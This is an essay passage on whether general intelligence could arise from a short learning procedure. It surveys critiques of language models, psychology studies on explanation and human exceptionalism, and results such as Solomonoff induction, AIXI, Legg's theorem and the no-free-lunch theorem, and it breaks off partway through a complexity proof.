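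In 2022, Hofstadter was still unimpressed by language models. He reported in *The Economist* that GPT-3, asked when someone had transported the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt for the second time, answered October 2016. A year later, in a podcast interview, he described the trauma of watching his core beliefs collapse and said that AI would soon eclipse human beings. He had never thought that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and he attributed this to his own naivety.

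That summer, in *The Atlantic*, he also attacked an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice at a reader's request. He said its style was nothing like his, and that he was baffled that thoughtful people would let opaque systems do their intellectual work. He could consistently think that the essay was bad and that GPT-4's successors would surpass him. His change of mind is notable because he had argued for decades that thought needs a rich structure. But he was reacting to what the systems did, and had no new evidence about how they did it.

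### "Just" predicting the next word

Critics often say that language models "just" predict the next word. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the claim more carefully in 2020, arguing that a system trained only on text learns which words go together, but not what the words refer to.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. After listening long enough, it cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. It can manage small talk. But when she says a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't help, because it knows nothing about bears or sticks. Its earlier replies seemed to make sense because she supplied the meaning, as ELIZA's users did.

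The same view was common in 2025. In *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* that language models are "impressive probability gadgets" that guess which word is likely to come next and do not think. Benjamin Riley argued in *The Verge* that a model of language is not a model of thought. He cited evidence from neuroscience that some people who lose most of their language after brain damage can still do arithmetic or play chess, and concluded that thinking must be something other than language.

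These arguments are right that fluent text is poor evidence of understanding, as ELIZA showed, but they are weaker on what predicting text can require. Ilya Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the culprit. To predict the next word well, a system has to use the clues. A model might still guess from the conventions of the genre, so the example shows that next-word training can reward reasoning, but not that any model reasons. Riley's argument doesn't rule out this possibility, because even though human thought may not depend on language, people write down a great deal of their reasoning, and a system that learns to predict the text could learn some of the reasoning too.

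The octopus also has much less to learn from than a language model, which trains on many descriptions of bears, sticks and how people have used them. Those descriptions don't give the model any experience of a bear, but they may be enough for it to give useful advice. And next-word prediction is only the first stage of training. Developers later reward models for solving mathematical problems or writing programs that pass tests. The models still produce one token at a time, but the reward depends on whether the answer works, not on whether a person would have written it.

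The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, answered the critics in a 2024 lecture on human specialness. He called their position "justaism", because its followers say GPT is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" stochastic parrot. He asked what they are "justa" themselves, since someone could equally call a person a bundle of neurons and synapses. When a commenter on his blog said GPT only seems to learn and interpret sentences, he replied that it would then only seem to change civilization.

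Aaronson's first reply refutes the argument that a dull description of the parts proves there is no thought, since that argument would also rule out human thought. But the reply doesn't show that language models and brains have anything else in common, and Bender and Koller think they differ because people connect words with things. Aaronson's second reply matters to anyone who wants to predict a model's effects, but it would be just as true of a system that worked well and understood nothing. What the network computes when it selects a word is a separate question, which researchers can investigate by looking inside it.

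## Psychology experiments on explanation and human uniqueness

Psychologists can learn more than the stories about Kasparov and Hofstadter show by changing one factor while holding the others constant, or by asking hundreds of people the same questions. Few have asked about learning algorithms, but many have studied what people want from an explanation and what they think sets humans apart. Their results test an obvious account of the intuition, that people doubt simple explanations of intelligence because intelligence seems complex to them.

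### What people think science can explain

Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018), in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, asked 317 people online about 46 mental phenomena, such as falling in love, reaching for objects and using language. For each one, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that science could one day fully explain it, and how uncomfortable that idea made them. Each person then rated all 46 on one other quality, such as how complex the phenomenon is or whether only humans have it, and about 50 people rated each quality.

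Gottlieb and Lombrozo averaged the ratings for each phenomenon and calculated the correlation between the averages. A correlation of −1 would mean that the more a phenomenon had the quality, the less people thought science could explain it, without exception, while 0 would mean no such tendency.

| Quality of the phenomenon | Correlation with "science could explain it" | Correlation with comfort at the idea |
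|---|---|---|
| Only the person having it can know what it is like | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| Unique to humans | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Under conscious control | −0.39 | −0.32 |
| Important to a person's identity | −0.39 | −0.53 |
| A sign of abnormal functioning | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Complex | −0.06 | −0.12 |

Complexity itself did not seem to make people doubt that science could explain something. How complex they rated the phenomena accounted for less than half a per cent of the variation in whether they thought science could explain them (0.06² = 0.0036), while private experience accounted for about 45 per cent.

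Two opposing tendencies could have hidden an effect of complexity. People rated complex phenomena as more private, which was associated with doubt in science, but also as less controllable and more abnormal, which was associated with confidence in it. Gottlieb and Lombrozo checked for this with a regression, which estimates the contribution of each quality while holding the others constant, and complexity still made no significant difference.

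The result is imprecise because it is based on only 46 phenomena. If they are treated as a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.34 and 0.23, which rules out a strong link but not a modest one. Participants also rated the complexity of each phenomenon, not of its explanation. Someone might believe that science will fully explain language, but only with a very complicated theory. The study therefore provides evidence about claim (c), that no procedure could think, but much less about whether people expect the procedure to be long.

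In a follow-up with 122 people, Gottlieb and Lombrozo had some participants rate whether only humans have an ability, and others rate whether the ability is part of what makes humans exceptional. Only humans file tax returns, for example, but hardly anyone would say this makes them exceptional. Ratings of exceptionalism correlated at −0.79 with the belief that science could explain a phenomenon, compared with −0.54 for ratings of uniqueness. When a regression included both, only exceptionalism significantly predicted that belief.

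This fits Turing's suspicion that people resist the idea of thinking machines because they value their own superiority. It doesn't prove him right, because the study didn't experimentally change participants' beliefs. People may doubt that science can explain music because they think music makes humans exceptional, or they may consider music exceptional because it seems hard to explain.

Gottlieb and Lombrozo repeated the study with 92 phenomena, first with 317 new people online and then with 299 Berkeley students. In both groups, people again tended to doubt that science could explain a phenomenon if they thought it involved private experience, made humans exceptional or was under conscious control. The students had taken four psychology courses on average, but the number of courses had almost no relation to their answers (r = −0.02). The later studies left out complexity because it had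 made no difference in the first, so they did not retest that finding.

The doubt was also mild. Both groups leaned slightly towards thinking science could explain the phenomena, with average scores of about 4.8 where 4 was neutral, and most participants were fairly comfortable with the idea. Because these scores are averaged over many phenomena, people could still strongly doubt that science could explain a few of them.

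### Preferences for simple and complex explanations

Psychologists have also tested how complicated people want an explanation to be. In 2007, Lombrozo told participants about an alien with two symptoms. The alien could have either one disease that caused both symptoms or two diseases that each caused one. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, report that people consistently preferred the single disease unless the pair was at least ten times more probable.

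Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues found the reverse in 2017 when they used real-world questions, such as why China's population had kept growing after 35 years of the one-child policy. Some participants read that ethnic minorities and rural people were exempt. Others read that people were living longer and that richer couples could pay the fines. A third group read both explanations, and people preferred the combined version.

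Lim and Oppenheimer thought both results could be right, because Zemla's events were more complicated than Lombrozo's. They proposed a complexity-matching hypothesis, that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. If people think about intelligence this way, a short learning procedure will seem unsatisfying simply because intelligence is so varied.

They tested the hypothesis in four studies. In the first, 286 people read about a successful company, a university having a great year, a struggling baseball team and a failing employee. Some versions gave one detail, such as the university's rise into the national top twenty, and others gave three. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how complex a satisfying explanation would have to be. The average rating was 4.95 for events described with one detail and 5.59 for events described with three. The difference is statistically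 reliable but small, about 0.3 standard deviations.

In the second study, 201 people wrote their own explanations. Two raters, who didn't know which version a writer had seen, judged the explanations of three-detail events to be more complex, with average scores of 4.53 against 4.04 on a 10-point scale. These averages are higher than the ones the paper gives for any of the four events, so the exact figures are doubtful, though the difference is in the same direction for all four. The explanations of three-detail events were also longer, at 31 words against 26, but contained almost the same number of causes, 1.29 against 1.26. The raters' scores correlated at 0.87 with word count, so the raters may have been judging mostly length.

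In the third study, 523 people rated how satisfied they were with explanations from the second study. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points when the event was complex and by 0.24 when it was simple. Lim and Oppenheimer predicted this difference, but people preferred more complex explanations even for simple events. If people wanted an explanation to be as complex as the event, their satisfaction with explanations of simple events should have fallen once the explanations became too complex. Lim and Oppenheimer called the support for their hypothesis modest.

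Longer descriptions might have led people to expect longer answers, so the fourth study gave 253 people two details about every event and varied whether the details agreed. For example, a university might rise in the rankings and attract either strong or weak students. People expected a more complex explanation when the details conflicted (5.67 versus 5.15). This is the best evidence for the hypothesis because it removes the difference in length. However, the study only tested what people expect a good explanation to look like, and participants never had to decide which of two explanations was true.

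Lim and Oppenheimer also cite earlier research showing that even six-year-olds tend to assume that a machine with more varied functions has more complicated parts inside. The assumption is sensible for kitchen gadgets but fails for computers, which, as Turing pointed out, need no new parts for a new task. General intelligence covers an extremely wide range of functions, so a person who reasons this way would expect a great deal of machinery inside, which is claim (b), about the finished mind. The person would reach claim (a), about the learning procedure, only by also assuming that somebody had to design the machinery piece by piece.

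### When more causes are more likely

Samuel Johnson, Joseph Valenti and Frank Keil proposed another way to reconcile the findings in 2019. On their account, people use simplicity to estimate two different probabilities, and the estimates pull in opposite directions. The first is the prior, which is how probable an explanation is before anyone considers the evidence. The second is the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Multiplying the two shows how well each explanation does:

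P(explanation | evidence) ∝ P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation)

Suppose a company has a bad year during a recession, and nobody knows yet whether a new competitor has also appeared. In a recession, companies like it have a bad year 30 per cent of the time without a new competitor and 80 per cent of the time with one. If new competitors appear in one year in ten, the probability of a bad year and no new competitor is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the probability of a bad year and a new competitor is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The simple explanation, the recession alone, is then more than three times as probable as the complex one. If competitors appear in one year in two, the probabilities are 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so the complex explanation is more probable.

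A preference for simple or complex explanations isn't necessarily a mistake. Lombrozo told her participants that the diseases always caused their symptoms, so the complex explanation was no more likely than the simple one. In Zemla's questions, one cause might not have seemed enough to produce the result. Johnson and his colleagues also found that people preferred simple explanations more strongly for physical events than for social ones, perhaps because social events tend to have more causes.

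Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, tested parts of this account with the alien diseases. The 233 people in their first study rated the single disease about 36 points higher than the pair on a 100-point scale. As in Johnson and his colleagues' work, they gave it a higher prior, 33 per cent against 23. But they also gave it a higher likelihood, 81 per cent against 66, the opposite of the earlier result. In a supplementary study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo obtained both patterns and traced the difference partly to the wording, which affected whether people thought the two symptoms would occur together. The pull towards complexity therefore seems to depend on the case.

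People's estimates of these probabilities did not fully account for their preference for the simple explanation. After a correction for the priors and likelihoods, the single disease still had a 27-point advantage. In the second study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave another 233 people the probabilities instead of asking for estimates. The corrected advantage fell from about 28 points to 13 when people judged how probable an explanation was, but only from 28 to 24 when they judged how satisfying it was. People seem to rely on simplicity partly as a shortcut when a probability is hard to work out, and partly because they like simple explanations.

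This matters for the debate about intelligence because the more satisfying explanation isn't always the more probable one. Someone who hears that a language model learned by predicting the next word may reject the explanation because it is unsatisfying. Or she may doubt it because she doesn't see how such a procedure could produce a system that writes working programs. This second doubt is reasonable, and watching the procedure produce such a system should reduce it, even if she finds the explanation no more satisfying than before.

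The experiments on domains may also explain why Nielsen's comparison with Newton persuades some people and not others. Gravitation and the periodic table are physical cases, where people favour simple explanations. Someone who thinks the mind is more like a society than a planet will probably expect many causes. This is a guess, since Johnson and his colleagues did not ask about artificial intelligence, and all these studies measure simplicity by counting causes or rating descriptions. A learning procedure can have a very short program and still depend on a trillion words of text, and it isn't clear whether participants would count that as one cause or many.

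### What counts as human after news about AI

Gottlieb and Lombrozo's work suggests that people protect the abilities they think make humans exceptional. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford, asked whether news about machines changes which abilities those are. In Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), Santoro recalls that people discussing AlphaGo's victories at Go often seemed defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do.

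Santoro and Monin published five studies in 2023, with a total of 5,111 participants. They began with a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were things they thought AI could also do, such as using logic, using language and remembering. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. The 200 people they surveyed rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

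In the main test, about 800 people read an article, half of them about the "artificial intelligence revolution" and half about the remarkable attributes of trees, and then rated how essential each human attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect, which is also the name for the historical pattern.

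Santoro and Monin ran further experiments to test whether participants had rated the attributes differently because any humanlike description of a non-human thing has this effect, or because they had guessed what the researchers wanted. The effect still appeared, and a simple statement that AI was improving was enough to produce it.

Repeating the result within one project is reassuring, but less so than a replication by an independent group. A reliable result in this design also doesn't mean that many people changed their minds, because a comparison between two groups of 400 will usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation.

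The result also differs from the historical AI effect. If people redefined intelligence to exclude machines, they should have started to treat logic and language as less essential to being human. Santoro and Monin expected this but didn't find it. Their participants rated the shared attributes the same as before and rated the others higher. Most of those others, such as love and spirituality, have little to do with intelligence, so a person can value them more after reading about AlphaGo and still think that AlphaGo is intelligent.

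In three later experiments with 920 participants, people who had been led to see robots as more capable of acting for themselves rated that ability as less essential to humanity. A sense of threat to human distinctiveness accounted for the change. The difference from Santoro and Monin's result could come from the robots, the sample or the trait, and nobody has yet settled which.

Experience with language models may also have changed how people react to AI. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin noted that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They wondered whether people who use these systems routinely still feel threatened. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found that after exposure to language models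 people rated mental attributes as less unique to humans but rated their own minds more highly. This suggests that contact with a capable machine can weaken the belief that humans are unique. It doesn't contradict Santoro and Monin, because an attribute can be essential to humans without being unique to them, as breathing is.

Machines can also change how people see each other. Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that when robots and virtual assistants showed social and emotional abilities, people attributed humanlike minds to them and then saw real people as less human. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the effect reversed when a dancing robot also had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, and people saw others as more human. People may compare themselves with a machine that seems similar and contrast themselves with one that seems alien. If so, the defensive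 reaction to progress in AI that Santoro noticed would depend on how people picture the machine.

Unlike these experiments, *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) asked participants to judge work attributed to a machine. People liked the same artwork less when its label said that AI had made it. They also considered it less creative and felt less awe, and the difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Since only the label changed, the artwork's quality can't explain the result. But people may have good reasons to care who made a picture, such as an interest in what the artist meant by it, so a lower rating doesn't always reflect prejudice about what machines can do.

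### Knowing how a machine works

Turing and Weizenbaum both described people who stopped admiring a program when they learned how it worked. One possible reason is that people hold machines to a standard they don't apply to each other. Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner argued in 2022 that most people don't know how either humans or algorithms make decisions, but think they understand human decisions better. Psychologists can expose this kind of illusion by asking people to rate their understanding of a process, explain it step by step, and then rate their understanding again. The rating usually drops once people discover how little they can explain.

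Bonezzi and his colleagues attributed the illusion partly to projection. A person who imagines how she would read a medical scan assumes that a doctor does something similar, but she doesn't assume this about an algorithm. If this is right, a program may seem different from human thought mainly because we have a mechanical account of the program and no comparable account of the human. But the finding concerns how well people think they understand a decision, not how complicated they think the process is, so someone could find algorithms mysterious and still think they are simple.

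Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel examined the other side of Weizenbaum's complaint in 2025. Across several studies, they found that people with lower AI literacy were typically more receptive to using AI, though most people they surveyed expected the opposite. People with lower literacy were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. Their receptivity didn't come from thinking AI was more capable or more ethical. The link between lower literacy and receptivity was weaker or absent for tasks that didn't seem to require human qualities.

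This fits Weizenbaum's view, but comparing people who already differ in AI literacy can't show that learning how AI works removes the magic, because people who know more about AI may also have seen more of its failures. Losing a sense of magic is also different from deciding that a system isn't intelligent, since a biologist can understand how a heart works without thinking any less of what it does.

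Experiments that vary the description of a language model come closer to testing the effect of an explanation. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) gave 529 participants news stories that described the models in either humanlike or computational terms. Participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below human adults. The description made no difference to how much of a mind they attributed to ChatGPT, so on this evidence, calling a model a computation doesn't by itself make people think less of it.

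In another experiment, reported in *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions*, people who watched a short video presenting the models as companions did attribute more mental capacities to them. The two results may differ because a video is more vivid than a news story, or because a companion suggests a relationship that a humanlike metaphor doesn't. Either way, the second result shows that people can be led to credit a model with more, much as in the ELIZA effect, but it isn't evidence that a simple mechanism leads them to credit it with less.

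People's judgments also depend heavily on what researchers ask. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants for agency, which covers planning and acting. Stone's participants, who were asked about thinking, placed ChatGPT above animals. Both groups rated ChatGPT very low for experience, and in the first study it scored about the same as a rock for capacity to feel pleasure and pain. This matches Gottlieb and Lombrozo's finding that the things people think science can't explain are distinguished more by private experience than by complexity. A person who denies that ChatGPT has a mind may therefore be thinking about feelings, and may have no objection to calling it intelligent.

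### An experiment on simplicity itself

This evidence on simplicity and machines is indirect. Stone's stories varied the metaphor and Millet's labels varied the supposed maker, but neither varied how simple the system was. A direct test would have to keep a system's performance fixed and vary only what people are told about its complexity.

Everyone in such an experiment would see the same system's answers to a wide range of tasks, and the same scores. Some participants would hear that the training program was 200 lines long, and others that it was two million. Half of each group would hear that the trained model contained a few thousand numbers, and the other half that it contained hundreds of billions. A fifth group would see the answers with no account of how the system worked. The descriptions would have to be equally long and equally easy to read, since Lim and Oppenheimer's second study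 shows how easily people can mistake length for complexity.

Participants would rate how intelligent the system is, then bet small sums on how well it would do on tasks they hadn't seen. The bets would help distinguish two reasons for a low rating. Someone who rates the system as unintelligent but bets that it will succeed expects it to do well and just won't call it intelligent. Someone who also bets against it believes that a simple system can't have general ability, and probably thinks its good answers came from a narrow trick.

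Comparing the 200-line program with the two-million-line one would test for resistance to a simple learning procedure, and comparing the small model with the large one would test for resistance to a simple finished mind. If all four groups gave lower ratings than the fifth, the likely cause would be the explanation itself, regardless of the system's complexity. With 400 people in each group, the comparisons of program length and model size would each have 800 people on either side, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations.

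The main difficulty is that participants might not believe the descriptions. A person who is sure that intelligence must be complicated could reject the claim that 200 lines of code trained a system with such broad abilities, and rate the system as if she had never heard the claim. Researchers would therefore have to ask participants how plausible they found the description of the program and, separately, that of the model. If people found a short program much harder to believe than a small model, or the reverse, researchers would learn which kind of simplicity people resist.

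## Mathematical results on short, general learning procedures

Psychologists can find out whether people resist the idea of a short learning procedure, but whether such a procedure could work is partly a mathematical question. Mathematicians have studied it since the early 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict the next symbol in any sequence.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method considers every possible computer program, discards those whose output doesn't match the data so far, and predicts with all the others. It gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is an exact version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

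The weights also have a natural meaning as probabilities, which Marcus Hutter used in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Suppose someone feeds a universal computer a series of coin flips instead of a program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular three-bit program is 1/8. Adding up these chances for every program whose output starts with x gives the probability of x:

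M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over every program p whose output starts with x

Suppose there were only three programs:

- A is 2 bits long, has weight 1/4, and prints 000000…
- B is 3 bits long, has weight 1/8, and prints 010101…
- C is 5 bits long, has weight 1/32, and prints 010111…

All three print 0 first. For the second symbol, A prints 0 while B and C print 1, so the probability of a 1 is (4 + 1)/(8 + 4 + 1) = 5/13, or about 0.38. If a 1 appears, A is ruled out. B and C then agree until the fifth symbol, where B's larger weight gives 0 a probability of 4/5. If that symbol is 0, only B is left. The predictor's total loss, measured in bits as in next-word training, is then log₂(13/5) + log₂(5/4), or about 1.7 bits. If B is the source, the loss will not increase any further.

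With all programs included, there are always some left that fit the data so far and will go wrong later. But the total penalty still has a limit. If a program p generates the data, it contributes 2^(−length(p)) to M(x), so M(x) can't fall below that. Therefore, however many symbols arrive,

−log₂ M(x₁x₂…xₙ) ≤ length(p)

If the shortest such program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor loses at most 1,000 bits over the whole sequence. It loses at least one bit whenever it gives the right symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, even in a trillion symbols.

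A similar limit holds when the data are partly random. As Hay (2007) explains in *Universal semimeasures*, predictors of this kind outperform any other predictor except for a penalty no larger than that predictor's complexity. For any computable predictor q,

penalty of M ≤ penalty of q + K(q) + c

where K(q) is the Kolmogorov complexity of q, the length of the shortest program for it, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the data.

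No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general procedure can identify them all, so a computer trying to calculate M(x) could not always determine whether a program would print anything more.

### AIXI

In the same paper, Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. It considers every program that could be its environment, meaning every program that would have produced the observations and rewards so far in response to its actions. It then picks the plan with the highest score:

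score of a plan = Σ 2^(−length(q)) × (total future reward from the plan if q is the environment)

A plan specifies what to do after anything that might happen. Suppose two possible environments remain, with weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A cautious plan earns 10 points in the first and none in the second, for a weighted score of 1.25. A bolder plan earns 5 points in the first and 30 in the second, for a weighted score of about 1.56, so AIXI chooses the bolder plan.

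AIXI's definition takes a few lines and contains no facts about chess, language or anything else. It depends on Solomonoff's method, so no computer can run it either. If it were a program, it would be a strong argument against claim (a), that the learning procedure must be complicated. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. The number of steps it needs doubles with every bit of allowed length. At 1,000 bits, only 125 characters of code, it needs at least 10³⁰¹ steps for each decision.

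AIXI shows that general ability can have a short definition, so the variety of things an intelligent agent can do does not prove that its description must be long. AIXI gives no estimate of how much longer the description must be for a machine to act on it with a realistic amount of computation, and this remains an open problem. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003) attributed AI researchers' long neglect of the theory to the amount of computation it seemed to require, and reported progress on practical variants. One general system had learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for any number of disks. The puzzle is very small compared with the environments AIXI can handle in theory.

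### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, a student of Hutter's who later co-founded DeepMind, looked for a computable method that would be nearly as short and general as Solomonoff's. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he proved that there isn't one, even by an easy standard. The predictor could use unlimited time, memory and data, and it counted as having learned a sequence if it eventually stopped making mistakes.

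His proof starts with any computable predictor p and builds a sequence that p always gets wrong:

1. Run p before it has seen any symbols, and write down the opposite of its prediction.
2. Run p on the sequence so far, and again write down the opposite.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

For example, suppose p predicts 0 at the start and after that always predicts a repeat of the last symbol. It first predicts 0, so the sequence begins with 1. It then predicts another 1, so the next symbol is 0, and so on. The result is 101010…, an easy pattern that p gets wrong at every step. A predictor that could also recognize alternation would do better on this sequence, but the same recipe would produce another sequence that it always gets wrong. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the recipe can estimate p's probabilities and use the less likely symbol.

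The program that writes this sequence consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p itself. If p could learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one would have to be more complex than n. It follows that

K(p) > n − c

where c is the length of the extra instructions. A predictor that can learn everything up to a complexity of a billion bits must itself be about a billion bits long. The same recipe shows why Solomonoff's method can't be computable. The method learns every computable sequence, so if it were computable it would have to learn the sequence that always contradicts it.

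Legg's predictor reads the whole sequence so far, so it is a learning procedure, not a trained model. His theorem therefore supports claim (a) for anyone who wants a procedure that can learn every sequence up to a high complexity. Legg also described a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits and is itself only slightly longer than n bits. But almost all of that length is a single number, the count of programs up to n bits long that go on printing forever, which is nothing like the machinery Minsky had in mind. The rest is a short loop that runs all the programs and compares their output with the data.

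The theorem also doesn't prevent a short procedure from learning very complicated things. A predictor that looks for repeating blocks can learn a sequence that repeats the same million random digits forever, even though the digits have no short description. Legg also proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, once n is large enough. The sequences that require a long predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute. By the 300th symbol, 2ⁿ is already about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Text, pictures and human conversation don't seem to come from processes that slow.

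This short predictor is useless in practice, however. After n symbols it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, so by the hundredth symbol it needs about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. There is also no guarantee of how soon it will stop making mistakes. Legg's results thus leave open whether a short procedure could learn what people need to learn with the data and computation available to them. He suggested limiting both the sequences and the predictors, and also asking how quickly the predictors learn, but warned that this would be much harder to analyse.

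Legg's final theorem, which is related to Gödel's, shows that when n is large, mathematicians cannot prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If such a proof existed, a short program could find one by searching through all possible proofs, then print the predictor it was about. Apart from a fixed part, the search program only needs to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so the predictor would have a complexity of about log₂ n. But a predictor that learns all these sequences must have a complexity of about n, which is a contradiction for large n. Legg estimated that such proofs become impossible at an n of around 1,000, and concluded that work on very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental.

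### No free lunch

*Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) summarizes the no-free-lunch theorem as saying that all learning algorithms are equivalent when averaged over all possible machine-learning problems. The theorem applies to learning procedures of any length.

A small example shows why. Two black or white pixels can form four pictures, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the four as "cat" or "not cat". Once a learner has seen the labels of three pictures, two of the 16 labelings still fit, and they differ on the fourth. If all labelings are equally likely, any prediction of the fourth label has a 50 per cent chance of being right, whatever method produced it. With nine pixels there are 512 pictures and about 10¹⁵⁴ labelings, so a learner can't hope to rule out all the wrong ones.

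The theorem averages over all labelings as if they were equally likely, which Roberts calls "clearly silly". Labels that mean something to people depend on what is in the picture, such as a cat's whiskers and pointy ears. Most possible labelings have no pattern, just as most strings have no short description, so the average is almost entirely over problems that nobody wants to solve. Some people infer from the theorem that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed method, and that a machine that handled many kinds would therefore need many methods, much as Minsky and Marcus expected. This follows only if all labelings are equally likely.

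In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Hutter replaced this average with one that gives more weight to structured problems, without favouring any particular class of them. Under this weighting, a general method can do better than chance. Whether real problems have such structure is an empirical question, and Roberts gives physics as an example where they do. If every subset of 100 particles could interact in its own way, there would be about 10³⁰ possible interactions to measure. If the particles sit on a three-dimensional grid and interact only with their neighbours, there are about 300. Physicists can learn the laws from a small number of experiments because the laws are sparse in this way, though those of human behaviour may be less so.

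Micah Goldblum and colleagues looked for a similar bias in neural networks in 2023. They found that language models tend to generate sequences of low complexity even before training, when their weights are random. Networks designed for images could also compress data from apparently unrelated fields, which means they had found regularities there. These results weaken the case that each subject needs a separate method. But a bias towards simple data falls far short of general intelligence, and it isn't a strict limit on what networks can learn. As Roberts points out, many of them can also memorize random labels, which no person could do.

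### Simplicity depends on the language

The reply to the no-free-lunch theorem relies on a distinction between simple and complicated problems, but the length of a description depends on the language. Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Mathematicians can often ignore this constant because it stays the same while the data grow. It matters more when judging whether one particular program is short. Karpathy's *microgpt* is 200 lines of Python, but it needs an interpreter to run, and a standard one takes hundreds of thousands of lines of C.

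*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) argues that there is no objective notion of complexity. Bennett considers a world with four states and a language with two words, a and b. The word a is true in states 1, 2 and 4, and b is true in states 1, 3 and 4. Saying that the world is in state 1 or 4 takes both words, "a and b", but would take only one if the language had a word for exactly those two states. If a language has a word for every possible set of states, every rule is one word long, so Occam's razor can't be used to choose between them.

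The same problem affects AIXI, which weighs programs by their length in a chosen language. Bennett cites Jan Leike and Hutter, who concluded in 2015 that claims about AIXI's performance are "entirely subjective". With a badly chosen language, AIXI can give so much weight to a disastrous environment that it never tries anything new.

Bennett thinks simple theories often predict well because of what he calls weakness, rather than simplicity itself. A weak rule imposes no more restrictions than the task requires, so it has a better chance of fitting new cases. In the two-word language, "a" leaves more possibilities open than "a and b", so the shorter statement is also the weaker one. People design languages to express useful general rules briefly, and Bennett argues that natural selection does something similar in organisms. In his earlier experiments, choosing the weakest rule instead of the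 shortest improved the rate of generalization by 110 to 500 per cent. But those experiments involved only binary arithmetic, and his proof that weakness is the best guide assumes that all tasks are equally likely, an assumption similar to the one behind the no-free-lunch theorem.

His objection is serious for close comparisons, such as whether a program fits within Nielsen's thousand lines. It matters less when the difference is very large. If someone invented a language in which a single word stood for all the common sense in Lenat's Cyc, a computer would still need a definition of that word about as long as Cyc.

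### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

Solomonoff and Legg allowed their predictors unlimited computation. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, limit computation and claim to prove that no procedure within that limit, short or long, can learn human-like cognition from data. They argue that learning the right program would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, so they aren't defending claim (c), that no procedure could think.

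They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of situations and of what people do in them. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She needs a program A that fits in her computer's memory and meets this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. If there are 100 possible behaviours and five of them are human-like, a random choice is right 5 per cent of the time. The program only has to beat that rate by a small margin, ε(n), and Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time.

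The proof relies on a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. It goes roughly like this:

1. A source produces strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than flipping a coin. The puzzle is to find out which is true.
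2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Run it several times on samples from the source, and test the resulting programs on new samples.
3. If the best of them clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there almost certainly isn't one.
4. A fast learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Computer scientists believe that this is impossible, so there is no such method.

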